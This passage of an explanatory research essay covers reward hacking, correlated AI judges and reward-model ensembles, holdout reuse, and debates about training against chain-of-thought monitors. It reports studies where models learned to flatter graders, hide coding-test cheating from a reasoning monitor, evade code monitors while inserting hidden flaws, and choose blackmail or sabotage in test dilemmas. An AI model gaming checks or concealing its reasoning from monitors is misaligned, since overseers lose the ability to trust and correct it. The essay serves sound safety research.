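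For simplicity, the model assumes that imitation reproduces the kept mixture exactly, so the agent neither discovers new solutions nor learns the flaw more easily than sound work. In practice a shortcut is probably easier to learn, which would make the result worse. The model also assumes that nobody inspects the attempts or replaces a check, and that the checks' ordinary mistakes are independent from round to round. If each check always gave the same verdict on the same kind of attempt, everything the developers kept would pass again, and the sound share would stay at 15%. Real checks probably fall between these two cases, since *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated calls to a verifier about one candidate are not independent.

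The result also depends heavily on how hard the task is. If a tenth of attempts are sound and the flaw is as rare as before, about 95% of what passes in the first round is sound. The flawed attempts still come to outnumber the sound ones, but not until the ninth round.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this effect of difficulty in real data from mathematical reasoning. The more attempts a model needed before one passed the verifier, the more likely that pass was to be false. For example, suppose a verifier passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If half of a model's attempts at a problem pass, about 1% of those passes are false. If only one attempt in 64 passes, about 64% are false. AI judges underestimated the verifier's error rate.

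*NOVA* (2026) describes the same danger for AI systems that search for new knowledge, and calls it the "contamination trap". If the rate of false passes stays fixed while real discoveries get rarer, invalid results can enter the collection faster than valid ones, and the system then learns from them.

### More votes and stricter checks

One response is to collect more votes on each candidate. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) calculates how many votes are needed over a long series of selections. If each independent vote has at most a one-in-three chance of approving a bad candidate, then requiring a majority of 18 log(M/δ) votes keeps the probability of any false selection in M selections below δ. For 1,000 selections and a 5% risk, that is 179 votes per candidate.

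This guarantee has to hold for each bad candidate, and good average accuracy does not ensure that. In the example of the five checks, bad attempts fool a given check 30% of the time on average, which is under one in three. But the flawed attempts fool it every time, so adding more votes would not catch them.

Another response is to make the checks stricter. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) observes that when there are many candidates, it is acceptable for a verifier to reject some correct ones as long as its passes are reliable. If the developers replace their five checks with stricter ones that pass only 60% of sound attempts and 10% of ordinary failures, each check's likelihood ratio doubles from 3 to 6. Yet the sound share of what passes in the first round drops from 15% to 7%, because only 8% of sound attempts now pass all five checks, while every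 attempt with the shared flaw still does. Stricter checks help here only if they are also stricter about that flaw.

### The winner of a thousand

Developers often use checks only to choose among candidates. In best-of-K selection, an agent produces K candidates and the developers pick the one that a panel of judges scores highest on average. The winner's score will usually be too high, because a candidate is more likely to win if the panel happens to overrate it.

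Afrin and Shihab proved a limit on this. Let v be the variance of the panel's average error, and suppose that the errors average zero and are no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution with that variance. Then

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm. The winner's overstatement can't be greater than the largest error among the K candidates, so it is enough to bound that:

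1. For any positive number λ, the largest of the errors z₁, …, z_K is at most (1/λ) log(e^{λz₁} + … + e^{λz_K}).
2. By assumption, each term in the sum averages at most e^{λ²v/2}, so the largest error averages at most (log K)/λ + λv/2.
3. This is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K).

Correlation between judges matters because it raises v. If each judge's errors have a variance of 1 and there are 1,000 candidates, the limits are:

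| Panel | Variance of the average error | Limit on expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 3.72 |
| Five independent judges | 0.20 | 1.66 |
| Five judges correlated at 0.4 | 0.52 | 2.68 |
| Unlimited judges correlated at 0.4 | 0.40 | 2.35 |

The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 1,000 to a million candidates raises it by a factor of 1.41, which the developers could cancel by halving v. With independent judges, that would take ten judges instead of five. But if the judges have a correlation of 0.4, adding more can't halve v, because v would have to fall to 0.26 and it can't go below 0.4 with any number of judges.

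A winner whose score overstates its quality may still be a good candidate. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates, with normally distributed errors and candidates whose quality varied as much as one judge's errors. The average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit. In a model like this, the winner's true quality keeps rising as more candidates are searched, but more slowly than its score. With five judges correlated at 0.4 and 1,000 candidates, the winner would score about 4.0 and have a true quality of about 2.6, compared with 3.2 for the best candidate available. More search can make the winner worse only if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows, or are associated with poor quality, as the shared flaw was.

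The limit also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors remain as well behaved given the search's full history. An agent that learns which mistakes score well would violate this condition, and Afrin and Shihab say that the result may not cover training in which the policy and the judges adapt to each other.

The tests on real judges were small. In one, a panel of four judges from three model families was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. Using the panel instead of one judge to choose among 32 candidates reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The shortfall from the best available candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. These figures treat another AI judge's judgments as the truth, so they may include that judge's errors.

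A second test avoided this by using GSM8K, where the answers are known. A weak model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and about 3% of them were correct. On the 120 test problems, a panel of five judges picked a correct answer 10% of the time, compared with 37% for perfect selection. The panel did 2.8 percentage points better than a single judge on average, but it still missed most of the possible gain.

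A check can also be consistent and related to correctness but useless for selection. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) used different checks to choose among 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. Choosing with a perfect check gave the right answer to 77% of the questions. Flipping 10% of its verdicts at random reduced this to 53%, and flipping half of them reduced it to 21%, the same as choosing blindly. A check of the answer's format alone also gave 21%.

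### Twenty-five reward models

Much of the evidence on training against a panel concerns reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers use their scores to train a language model, called the policy. A natural defence against reward hacking is to train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports the first careful test of this defence on human preference data. The team pretrained the same model on general text five times, with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times on examples of the task. This produced 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate news summaries.

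On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For the largest size on Reddit summaries, average accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models disagreed much more about outputs that one of them had selected. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models from other pretraining runs also gave the selected answer lower scores than models that shared the selecting model's pretraining. Similar accuracy on ordinary outputs was therefore a poor guide to how the models would behave under selection.

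The ensembles benefited from this variety. When the largest reward models were used to choose the best Reddit summary, an ensemble with five different pretraining runs beat the original policy on 90% of posts, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for the average single model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data. It also rated ensembles higher, but its ratings revealed more reward hacking in the policies trained with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a policy to raise its reward.

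Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the policies' writing that no ensemble had prevented:

- The assistant began to answer in lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data had this format, compared with roughly half after training.
- The Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest stretch they copied from the post also doubled.
- The news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual mistakes.

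Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. The preference data slightly favored longer and more extractive summaries, and training amplified this bias far beyond anything in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree usefully about borderline cases, but that a policy can move to unfamiliar outputs where they all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Selection can thus increase or reduce agreement between reward models, depending on what it selects for. A policy trained on one reward model exploits that model's own mistakes, which other models can detect. Training on an ensemble reduces this, leaving the policy to exploit mistakes that all the members share.

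### Later panels

The problem persists with newer language models. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model on GSM8K by asking AI judges "Is the answer correct?" and rewarding the model when they confidently answered yes. With a single judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training with the real answers. When training continued for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

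Rentschler and Roberts then used four judges from different model families, one of which was the model in training. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed at the same late stage because most of the judges endorsed the same empty arguments. Showing the judge the correct answer for some of the training problems did help. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw the answer for 10% of the problems and slipped only slightly at 1%. A small share was enough because empty arguments then sometimes earned nothing, which made them a less reliable strategy.

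Outputs that fool the checks used to train or select a system may also fool a held-out check, one used for neither purpose, even though it should be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against judges that reason before giving a verdict. The policies learned to write adversarial outputs, which exploit weaknesses common to many judges, and so also scored well with a separate, stronger judge and on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that AI judges grade.

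Retraining the judges as the policy changes is another possible defence, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that this can leave the judges and the policy with the same blind spots. The danger may be different for models that reason about who is grading them.

### Why a larger ensemble can herd

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) formally analyzes what ensembles can and can't fix. When developers train a language model to earn more reward, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model and choose its strength, λ. If this training reaches its optimum, it multiplies each output's original probability by e^{r/λ}, where r is the output's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

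Errors in the reward therefore have an exponential effect. If the reward model overrates an output by 1 point, the output's frequency relative to correctly scored outputs is e^{1/λ} times what it would be after training on the true reward. This factor is 2.7 when λ is 1, but 148 when λ is 0.2 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. When the penalty is weak, a mistake too small to matter in an ordinary test can dominate the policy's behaviour.

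Suppose the developers produce n reward models by the same method and average them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the policy's performance approaches what it would be if the reward were the method's long-run average, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the method has no bias, that average is the true reward and a large ensemble solves the problem. If the method overrates lists by a point on average, a large ensemble overrates them by almost exactly a point. This is the "herding" in Eisenstein and colleagues' title.

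The theorem describes training that reaches the best possible result for its penalty. In the paper's experiments, best-of-N selection came close to this result, but three common training methods fell well short. The experiments did not test the predictions about ensembles, though earlier findings by Eisenstein and colleagues fit them.

### A correlation that breaks

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this pattern into a definition of reward hacking. They start from a base policy, which represents the kind of behaviour designers have in mind when they choose a proxy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively (r > 0) with the true reward over the situations and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

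One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow of human drivers. The designers want short commutes and use average speed as a proxy, which is sensible because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in normal traffic. After training on average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps. This made highway traffic faster, but the cars stuck behind the blockage never arrived.

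The five-check example shows a similar breakdown. The correlation between passing all five checks and being sound is 0.29 in the first round, 0.22 in the second and −0.56 in the third. But by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, reward hacking would not begin until the fourteenth round, when the sound share drops below the 0.1% the agent started with. Their threshold is useful if the base policy is already acceptable, but it is too lenient if the base policy nearly always fails, because a policy can then mostly exploit the checks and still be an improvement.

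Their remedy is to optimise the proxy while staying close to what the base policy does. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

where each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's situations and actions have moved from the base policy's, and rises steeply when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely did. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain must exceed 0.6√χ² before the formula guarantees any improvement. The guarantee doesn't apply to a policy that does things the base policy never did.

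Laidlaw and colleagues subtracted a penalty based on χ² from the proxy reward and tested the result in several simulated environments. The chatbot test used a small reward model as the proxy and a large one as the truth. Higher figures are better, and those for traffic and blood glucose are in thousands:

| True reward | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Blood glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
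| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Trained on the proxy with the penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all four cases. It achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and blood glucose, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulator, where the proxy left out the political damage from restrictions. A policy that stays near the base policy can't improve much if good behaviour is very different from the base policy's.

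These figures are also best cases, because they come from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that developers can't choose the strength this way in practice, since the true reward is unknown during training. Their method trains the policy to do well under the worst of all the possible true rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. This improved the worst-case results, but developers still have to guess the correlation, and guarding against implausible rewards can make a policy too cautious. In their chatbot test, an ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the base policy.

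Laidlaw and colleagues' definition also limits what developers can infer from the measured correlations between AI judges. Kohli's figure of about two effective votes from nine judges describes unselected items. Once a policy has trained against those judges, they could provide fewer effective votes.

### Averaging or taking the lowest score

If one reward model in an ensemble scores an output too high, averaging the scores only reduces the error. Developers can instead use the lowest score. If an output deserves a 5 and three reward models give it 5, 5 and 11, the average is 7 and the lowest score is 5. But if an excellent output deserves an 8 and the models give it 8, 8 and 3, the lowest-score rule would probably discard it. If all three models give a 9 to an output that deserves a 5, the average and the lowest score are both 9.

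Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found a clear advantage for selecting on the lowest score rather than the average. They trained ensembles of five small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one, which stood in for human judgement. In some experiments they also reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement between people. With these noisy preferences, selecting on the average score eventually made the winners worse as the number of candidates per prompt rose to 12,500. Selecting on the lowest score did not, and neither did selecting on the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

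In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, which hurt performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues, using human preferences, instead found that the lowest score did worse overall, although it slightly beat the average for smaller models on Reddit summaries. Afrin and Shihab found no reliable difference on GSM8K, where choosing by the lowest score gave a correct answer 10.8% of the time and choosing by the average 10.0%. Four other rules, including the CARE method, did no better than the average.

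The kind of error probably explains much of this. Coste and colleagues' reward models learned from the same preferences, but random reversals leave each model with somewhat different mistakes, and taking the lowest score is good at removing those. It can't remove a preference for lists that every model shares. Rentschler and Roberts's panel had a similar limit, even though it averaged the logarithms of the judges' probabilities, which gives a sceptical judge extra weight. If three judges are 90% sure that an answer is correct and the fourth is only 1% sure, the ordinary average is 68%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 29%. The panel still collapsed, because too few judges were sceptical.

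Other ways of combining reward models have brought further gains but have not solved the problem. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, trained several specialised components inside one reward model and then merged them. In reinforcement learning, the better versions of their model generally outperformed ensembles that used the average score, the lowest score or a disagreement penalty. Quality, as measured by a larger reward model, still declined after its peak.

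The lowest-score rule can do more harm than good over repeated rounds. For pass-or-fail checks, the rule requires an attempt to pass every check, as in the example of the five checks, where the sound share peaked at 26%. If the developers had required only a simple majority, sound attempts would have made up only 0.6% of those that passed the first round, because many more ordinary failures would have got through. But a majority vote rejects fewer than 1% of sound attempts, so the flawed ones gain almost no advantage over them. By the sixth round, the ordinary failures are nearly gone and the sound share is 48%. It can't go much higher, because there were as many flawed attempts as sound ones at the start and neither rule can separate them.

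## Agents that learn or model the checks

Even if an agent knows nothing about the checks, selection can spread a flaw that they all miss. Many agents do know something about the checks, either because developers trained them on the results or because they can infer likely tests from a task's wording and setting. This matters for triangulation because the independence of a set of checks depends partly on which agent's work they are judging.

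### Two checks and two agents

Suppose a test suite and a reviewer each miss 20% of one agent's bad patches, and their misses are independent, so 4% of its bad patches get past both. A second agent has trained on the verdicts of both checks. Half of its bad patches are like the first agent's, and the other half have faults that neither check catches. Each check misses 60% of this agent's bad patches, and 52% get past both, compared with 36% if the misses were still independent. Although the tests and the reviewer are the same as before, the correlation between their misses has risen from 0 to 0.67, which makes the two checks equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

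A third check that had no role in the training might still miss only 20% of the second agent's bad patches. But it could miss more if it shares the blind spot the second agent has learned to exploit, and the check's record on the first agent's patches doesn't show whether it does.

An agent can also undermine the independence of checks just by inferring that it is being tested. If it behaves better whenever a situation looks like a test, every check run in such a situation will overrate it, even if the checks use completely different methods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's assessment of whether its models could cause a catastrophe, lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

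### Wimsatt's conjecture about heuristics

Wimsatt described the general problem decades before anyone trained an agent on its tests. In his account, a heuristic saves time or effort but doesn't guarantee the right answer, and its errors are systematic. He conjectured that "any heuristic, once we understand how it works, can be made to fail". Someone who understands the heuristic can construct a class of problems on which it always gives the wrong answer or no answer.

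Every check on a patch is a heuristic in this sense, which creates a difficulty for Wimsatt's own formula for parallel routes. In the earlier example, 0.8% of bad patches got past three independent checks, but the agent made its mistakes without regard to the checks. For an agent that understands the checks, the rarity of such patches matters less than how hard they are to find. Even blind trial and error would find one after about 125 bad patches.

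Wimsatt thought that biological adaptations fit his definition too. Each adaptation works in the organism's usual environment but would make the organism do the wrong thing in some other conditions. Those conditions are rare, because otherwise selection would remove the adaptation. A check is usually applied to work by agents that haven't adapted to it, and training agents on the check takes it out of this usual environment.

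Because a heuristic's errors are systematic, people can infer the heuristic from its pattern of mistakes and then correct for its bias. Developers can therefore benefit from understanding a check's weaknesses as much as an agent can. The conjecture concerns one heuristic at a time, so it doesn't imply that a single patch could defeat several very different checks at once.

### Error bounds and the history of a search

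The same problem limits the guarantee that a winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where K is the number of candidates and v measures the spread of the panel's average error. For a search that adapts to earlier scores, Afrin and Shihab state exactly how well behaved the errors must remain. Let z be the panel's error on the next candidate. For every number λ, positive or negative, they require that

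average of e^{λz}, given the history so far ≤ e^{λ²v/2}

The history includes every prompt, candidate, score and random choice observed so far. Because the inequality has to hold for small positive and negative values of λ, the expected error on the next candidate must be exactly zero whatever the history, so the panel must stay calibrated even for someone who has studied its entire record.

This fails even in a simple case. Suppose a panel overrates every answer written as a list by one point and underrates every answer in prose by one point. If half the candidates are lists, the errors average zero and v is 1. An agent that has learned from its scores to write only lists has an expected error of 1 on its next answer. With a single candidate, log K is zero, so the formula's limit on overstatement is also zero, but the score is one point too high.

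Afrin and Shihab also bound the average gap between the winner's true quality and the best candidate's at 2√(2v log K). That bound would be misleading here. All the candidates are lists with the same error, so the panel correctly picks the best of them, but a prose answer that the agent never proposed may have been better.

Developers therefore can't calibrate a panel once and rely on the result throughout a search. They would need fresh evidence of true quality as the agent's behaviour changed, and the panel's own scores can't supply it.

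### How feedback uses up a held-out check

A held-out check avoids this problem only while nobody acts on its results. Suppose a team has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers and 500 rules for guessing them, none better than a coin toss. The team submits each rule and learns only its total score. The best rule will probably get about 55%, a fairly harmless exaggeration. But if the team reverses every rule that scored below half and then takes a majority vote of all 500, the vote will get about 71% of the hidden questions right and still only 50% of new ones.

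Each score revealed a little about the hidden answers, and the vote combined this information without anyone seeing an answer. With 10,000 questions instead of 1,000, the same procedure would reach only about 57%, so a larger held-out set stays reliable for longer but loses its reliability in the same way.

In 2015 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed how to make such a set last much longer. Their method, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the team and the held-out data:

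1. The program scores each rule on the team's own training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two scores are close, it reports the training score, which tells the team almost nothing new about the held-out data.
3. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it reports the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.

In the example, nearly all the rules would score close to 50% on both sets, so the program would report their training scores. The team's vote would then gain no advantage on the hidden questions. The method can answer an enormous number of questions as long as few of them reveal a large gap between the two scores. When the budget runs out, the team needs new data.

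Holding out test cases protects against learning the peculiarities of a particular sample, but it does not make the check valid. If hidden tests all overlook the same kind of fault, an agent that produces this fault will do well on a fresh batch too. The protection also assumes that the held-out cases are typical of later ones, which is doubtful if an agent can distinguish tests from real work. Feedback can also reach the agent through its developers. If a team reads an audit, changes the training and runs the audit again, the audit loses some of its value as a held-out check, even if the training process never had access to the results.

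### Training on cases like the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared training that resembled a test with training that did not. The test put an AI agent in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, took the harmful option in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then trained copies of it on different sets of examples and measured the size of each set in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads.

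| Additional training | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Responses to the dilemmas had been a reasonable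 proxy for wider behaviour until models were trained on similar ones.

In the advice conversations, the person, not the AI, faced the dilemma, and the AI had no action to take. Training on them took about a twenty-eighth of the data to match the best result from similar dilemmas, and also gave the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit. Other indirect training also carried over. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement survived further reinforcement learning.

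The most natural interpretation is that an improved score is good evidence when the training was not aimed at the test. But Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their training data and judged them partly by these dilemmas. By the reasoning behind the reusable holdout, the dilemmas were no longer an entirely fresh test for the winning version. The separate audit helps answer this worry, although it too covers a limited set of failures.

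Outsiders have even less evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Anthropic acknowledges a related gap in a project where AI agents proposed remedies for ten alignment failures. It says the evaluations were only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that it did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive training on other tasks.

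### Whom a model tries to please

A model that has learned a narrow habit from its checks may behave badly when circumstances change, but one that has learned to seek the checks' approval is a harder problem because it can adapt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) starts from the familiar observation that a system can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. In one well-known case, a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right rather than to look for the coin.

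Researchers exposed that habit by moving the coin. It is harder to distinguish a model that seeks its grader's approval from one that aims to do the task, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what people want. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to distinguish them. The researchers trained a model on invented documents that described the grader's preferences as conflicting with those of users or developers. For example, documents might claim that the grader rewards long answers while users prefer short ones. The researchers then measured how often the model did what each side preferred.

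The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more often. Since all the versions received the same kind of documents, the difference probably comes from something the model acquired during the run.

The o3 result may not be a general result of reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after training on automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project on a model with a different training history, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that the effect depends on how a model is trained.

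### One strategy for many checks

One possible factor is how varied the training is. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety could likewise make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at first.

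Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose training lasts 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of any strategy that scores highly in that round's environment. Each environment has a trick that works only there. There is also a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. At the start, each trick has 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy.

| Number of environments | Rounds in each | More common after training |
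|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | The local trick, by 1,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 10 | About equal |
| 4 | 5 | The general strategy, by about 33 to 1 |
| 20 | 1 | The general strategy, by about 500 to 1 |

Training reinforces a general strategy in every environment, but a narrow trick only in the one where it works. Training in varied environments therefore removes narrow tricks, which is why developers want variety.

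Doing the task as intended is also a general strategy, and it probably starts with a large advantage. Kutasov and colleagues found that variety can help it. Their model improved faster on the dilemmas when they added different instructions and unneeded tools to some of its training conversations. Variety by itself does not favour pleasing the grader over doing the task as intended, because both strategies succeed in many environments.

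Whether an agent learns to do honest work or to please the grader depends on the checks' mistakes. Suppose that honest work starts with 100 times the weight of grader-pleasing, and that each round multiplies a strategy's weight by the share of its work that passes. If the checks wrongly reject 10% of honest work but never reject work tailored to them, honest work loses its lead after 44 rounds. Reducing wrongful rejections to 1% extends this to about 460 rounds. If the developers require work to pass five independent checks that each wrongly reject 10% of honest work, only 59% of honest work passes, and it loses its lead after nine rounds.

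So a diverse set of checks could select for one general way of passing checks, even though each was added to catch a different fault. This example assumes the worst case, that tailored work always passes. If the checks rejected tailored work more often than honest work, honest work would extend its lead in every round. The danger comes from adding checks to training that are hard for honest work to pass but easy for a model that understands them.

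### Should developers train against their checks?

Researchers disagree about whether this danger is a reason to keep certain checks out of training. They disagree most sharply about a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, and about detectors that read its internal activity. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects the main arguments and cautiously favours training on some proxies while reserving others for evaluation.

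Supporters of training on more proxies start from the fact that developers have no alternative to proxies. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, argues that all training applies pressure to some proxy for desired behaviour. If developers may reward outputs that look good to a judge, anyone who would forbid rewarding a signal from inside the model needs to explain why. Such a signal might capture things that are hard to specify through outputs, such as whether the model acted for the right reasons or only because it detected that it was being watched. Supporters can also point out that training on judges' ratings has so far produced models that are mostly helpful and honest.

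Some experiments suggest that strong proxies can produce the intended behaviour. The research group FAR used a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity to help label its training data. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained with reinforcement learning still lied more than 85% of the time. With a detector that caught more than about 80%, or with training that kept the model close to its honest starting point, they lied less than 25% of the time, though lying up to a quarter of the time is still a low standard of honesty. These figures are second-hand, because the post's author used an AI model to fill in the details of the studies.

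The argument against penalising a model for detected misbehaviour is that the penalty rewards the model both for behaving well and for misbehaving in ways the detector misses. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in 2022 about detectors of unaligned thoughts. Researchers at OpenAI later found an example when they penalised a model whose chain of thought revealed that it was cheating on coding tasks. The model kept cheating, but its chain of thought no longer made this obvious.

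Josh Levy replied that this experiment made concealment unusually attractive, because the monitor read the model's reasoning but not its actions. If the monitor had covered both, solving the task honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating. More generally, Kaufmann and colleagues found that training on the chain of thought makes it less informative when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output. Punishing a model for mentioning a trick that its output reward still encourages creates this conflict, while rewarding clear writing need not.

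Steven Byrnes raises a difficulty that better monitors may not solve. If a model keeps learning after its initial training, a fixed judge has to keep the model's values in place. Strong pressure to satisfy the judge may teach the model to exploit it, but weak pressure may not stop the model's values from drifting. The post's author hopes that regular training with several strong and different proxies could limit this drift. That is possible but hasn't been shown for models much more capable than their judges.

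Matt MacDermott's example helps explain why using a check to reject finished models is different from training on it. Suppose that 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Developers who discard every model that fails will end up with an aligned model half the time. If they train on the test instead, and models can easily satisfy it without becoming aligned, every model may pass and only 10% will be aligned.

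This comparison assumes that training on the test does not make models better. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developers would do better to train on it, even if the test became worthless afterwards. Rejecting models that fail also takes more training runs, since only 18% would pass and the developers would need between five and six runs on average. They would probably be tempted to change the training after each failure, and the test results would then be feedback for training.

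The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what a particular training signal does to a particular model, and only a check outside the training can answer that. Bronson Schoen argues that developers tend to assume a method is safe until somebody proves that it causes concealment, when they should have a reliable held-out detector first. Nanda replies that "internals" covers many techniques, and that one may still work after another has failed. Schoen seems right that developers should have to provide the evidence, because delaying a useful training method is much less harmful than discovering later that every available detector has stopped working. That risk is a reason to test such methods carefully, but it doesn't justify refusing to study them.

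### The cost of a consistent fake

Triangulation may still work on agents that know about the checks, and the main reason is that a consistent fake takes a lot of effort. A patch that removes a bug will pass well-designed tests, satisfy a reviewer who runs it and cause no complaints from users, all because the bug is gone. If the patch only appears to remove the bug, the agent has to find another way to satisfy each check and also make the results fit together.

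Suppose fixing a bug takes an agent 10 units of effort and faking a pass takes 3 units per check. Faking three checks then takes less effort than fixing the bug, but faking four takes more. The effort adds up this way only if the checks differ enough that the same deception can't pass two of them. The agent doesn't have to be honest, as long as doing the work is easier than faking it. This also limits Wimsatt's conjecture in practice, because even if every check has a weakness, exploiting all of them together might take a lot of effort.

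An experiment described in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* supports this argument. Anthropic researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put hidden flaws in code without alerting AI monitors. The model learned to use its reasoning to evade a monitor that read its finished code, and also one that read both the code and the reasoning. When it had to evade both monitors at once, its reasoning no longer helped it do so. But this is an old model, and a more capable one might have succeeded.

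Greater capability makes both faking and honest work easier, so it favours faking only if the effort of faking falls faster. An agent with a good general understanding of how people and AI judges evaluate work has already done most of the work needed to deceive them. If each additional check then takes only half a unit of effort to fake, the developers would need more than 20 dissimilar checks before a task that takes 10 units to do honestly became harder to fake than to do. This is why the general strategy that varied training can favour is dangerous.

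The argument is also weakest for tasks beyond an agent's ability, where people most need it because they are more likely to depend on indirect checks. The agent can't succeed honestly at these tasks, so a convincing imitation may be its only way to get a good score. The argument can fail in a different way if an agent has aims of its own and does honest work in every test because it expects a better opportunity later. Making fakery harder doesn't reveal such an agent, because it has nothing to fake during the tests.

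### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's risk report uses triangulation under these conditions. One of its central claims is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that is present across contexts. It supports this with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, an examination of how the company trained these models, and an assessment of their alignment. Anthropic concludes from each line alone that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and from all four together that it is "very unlikely".

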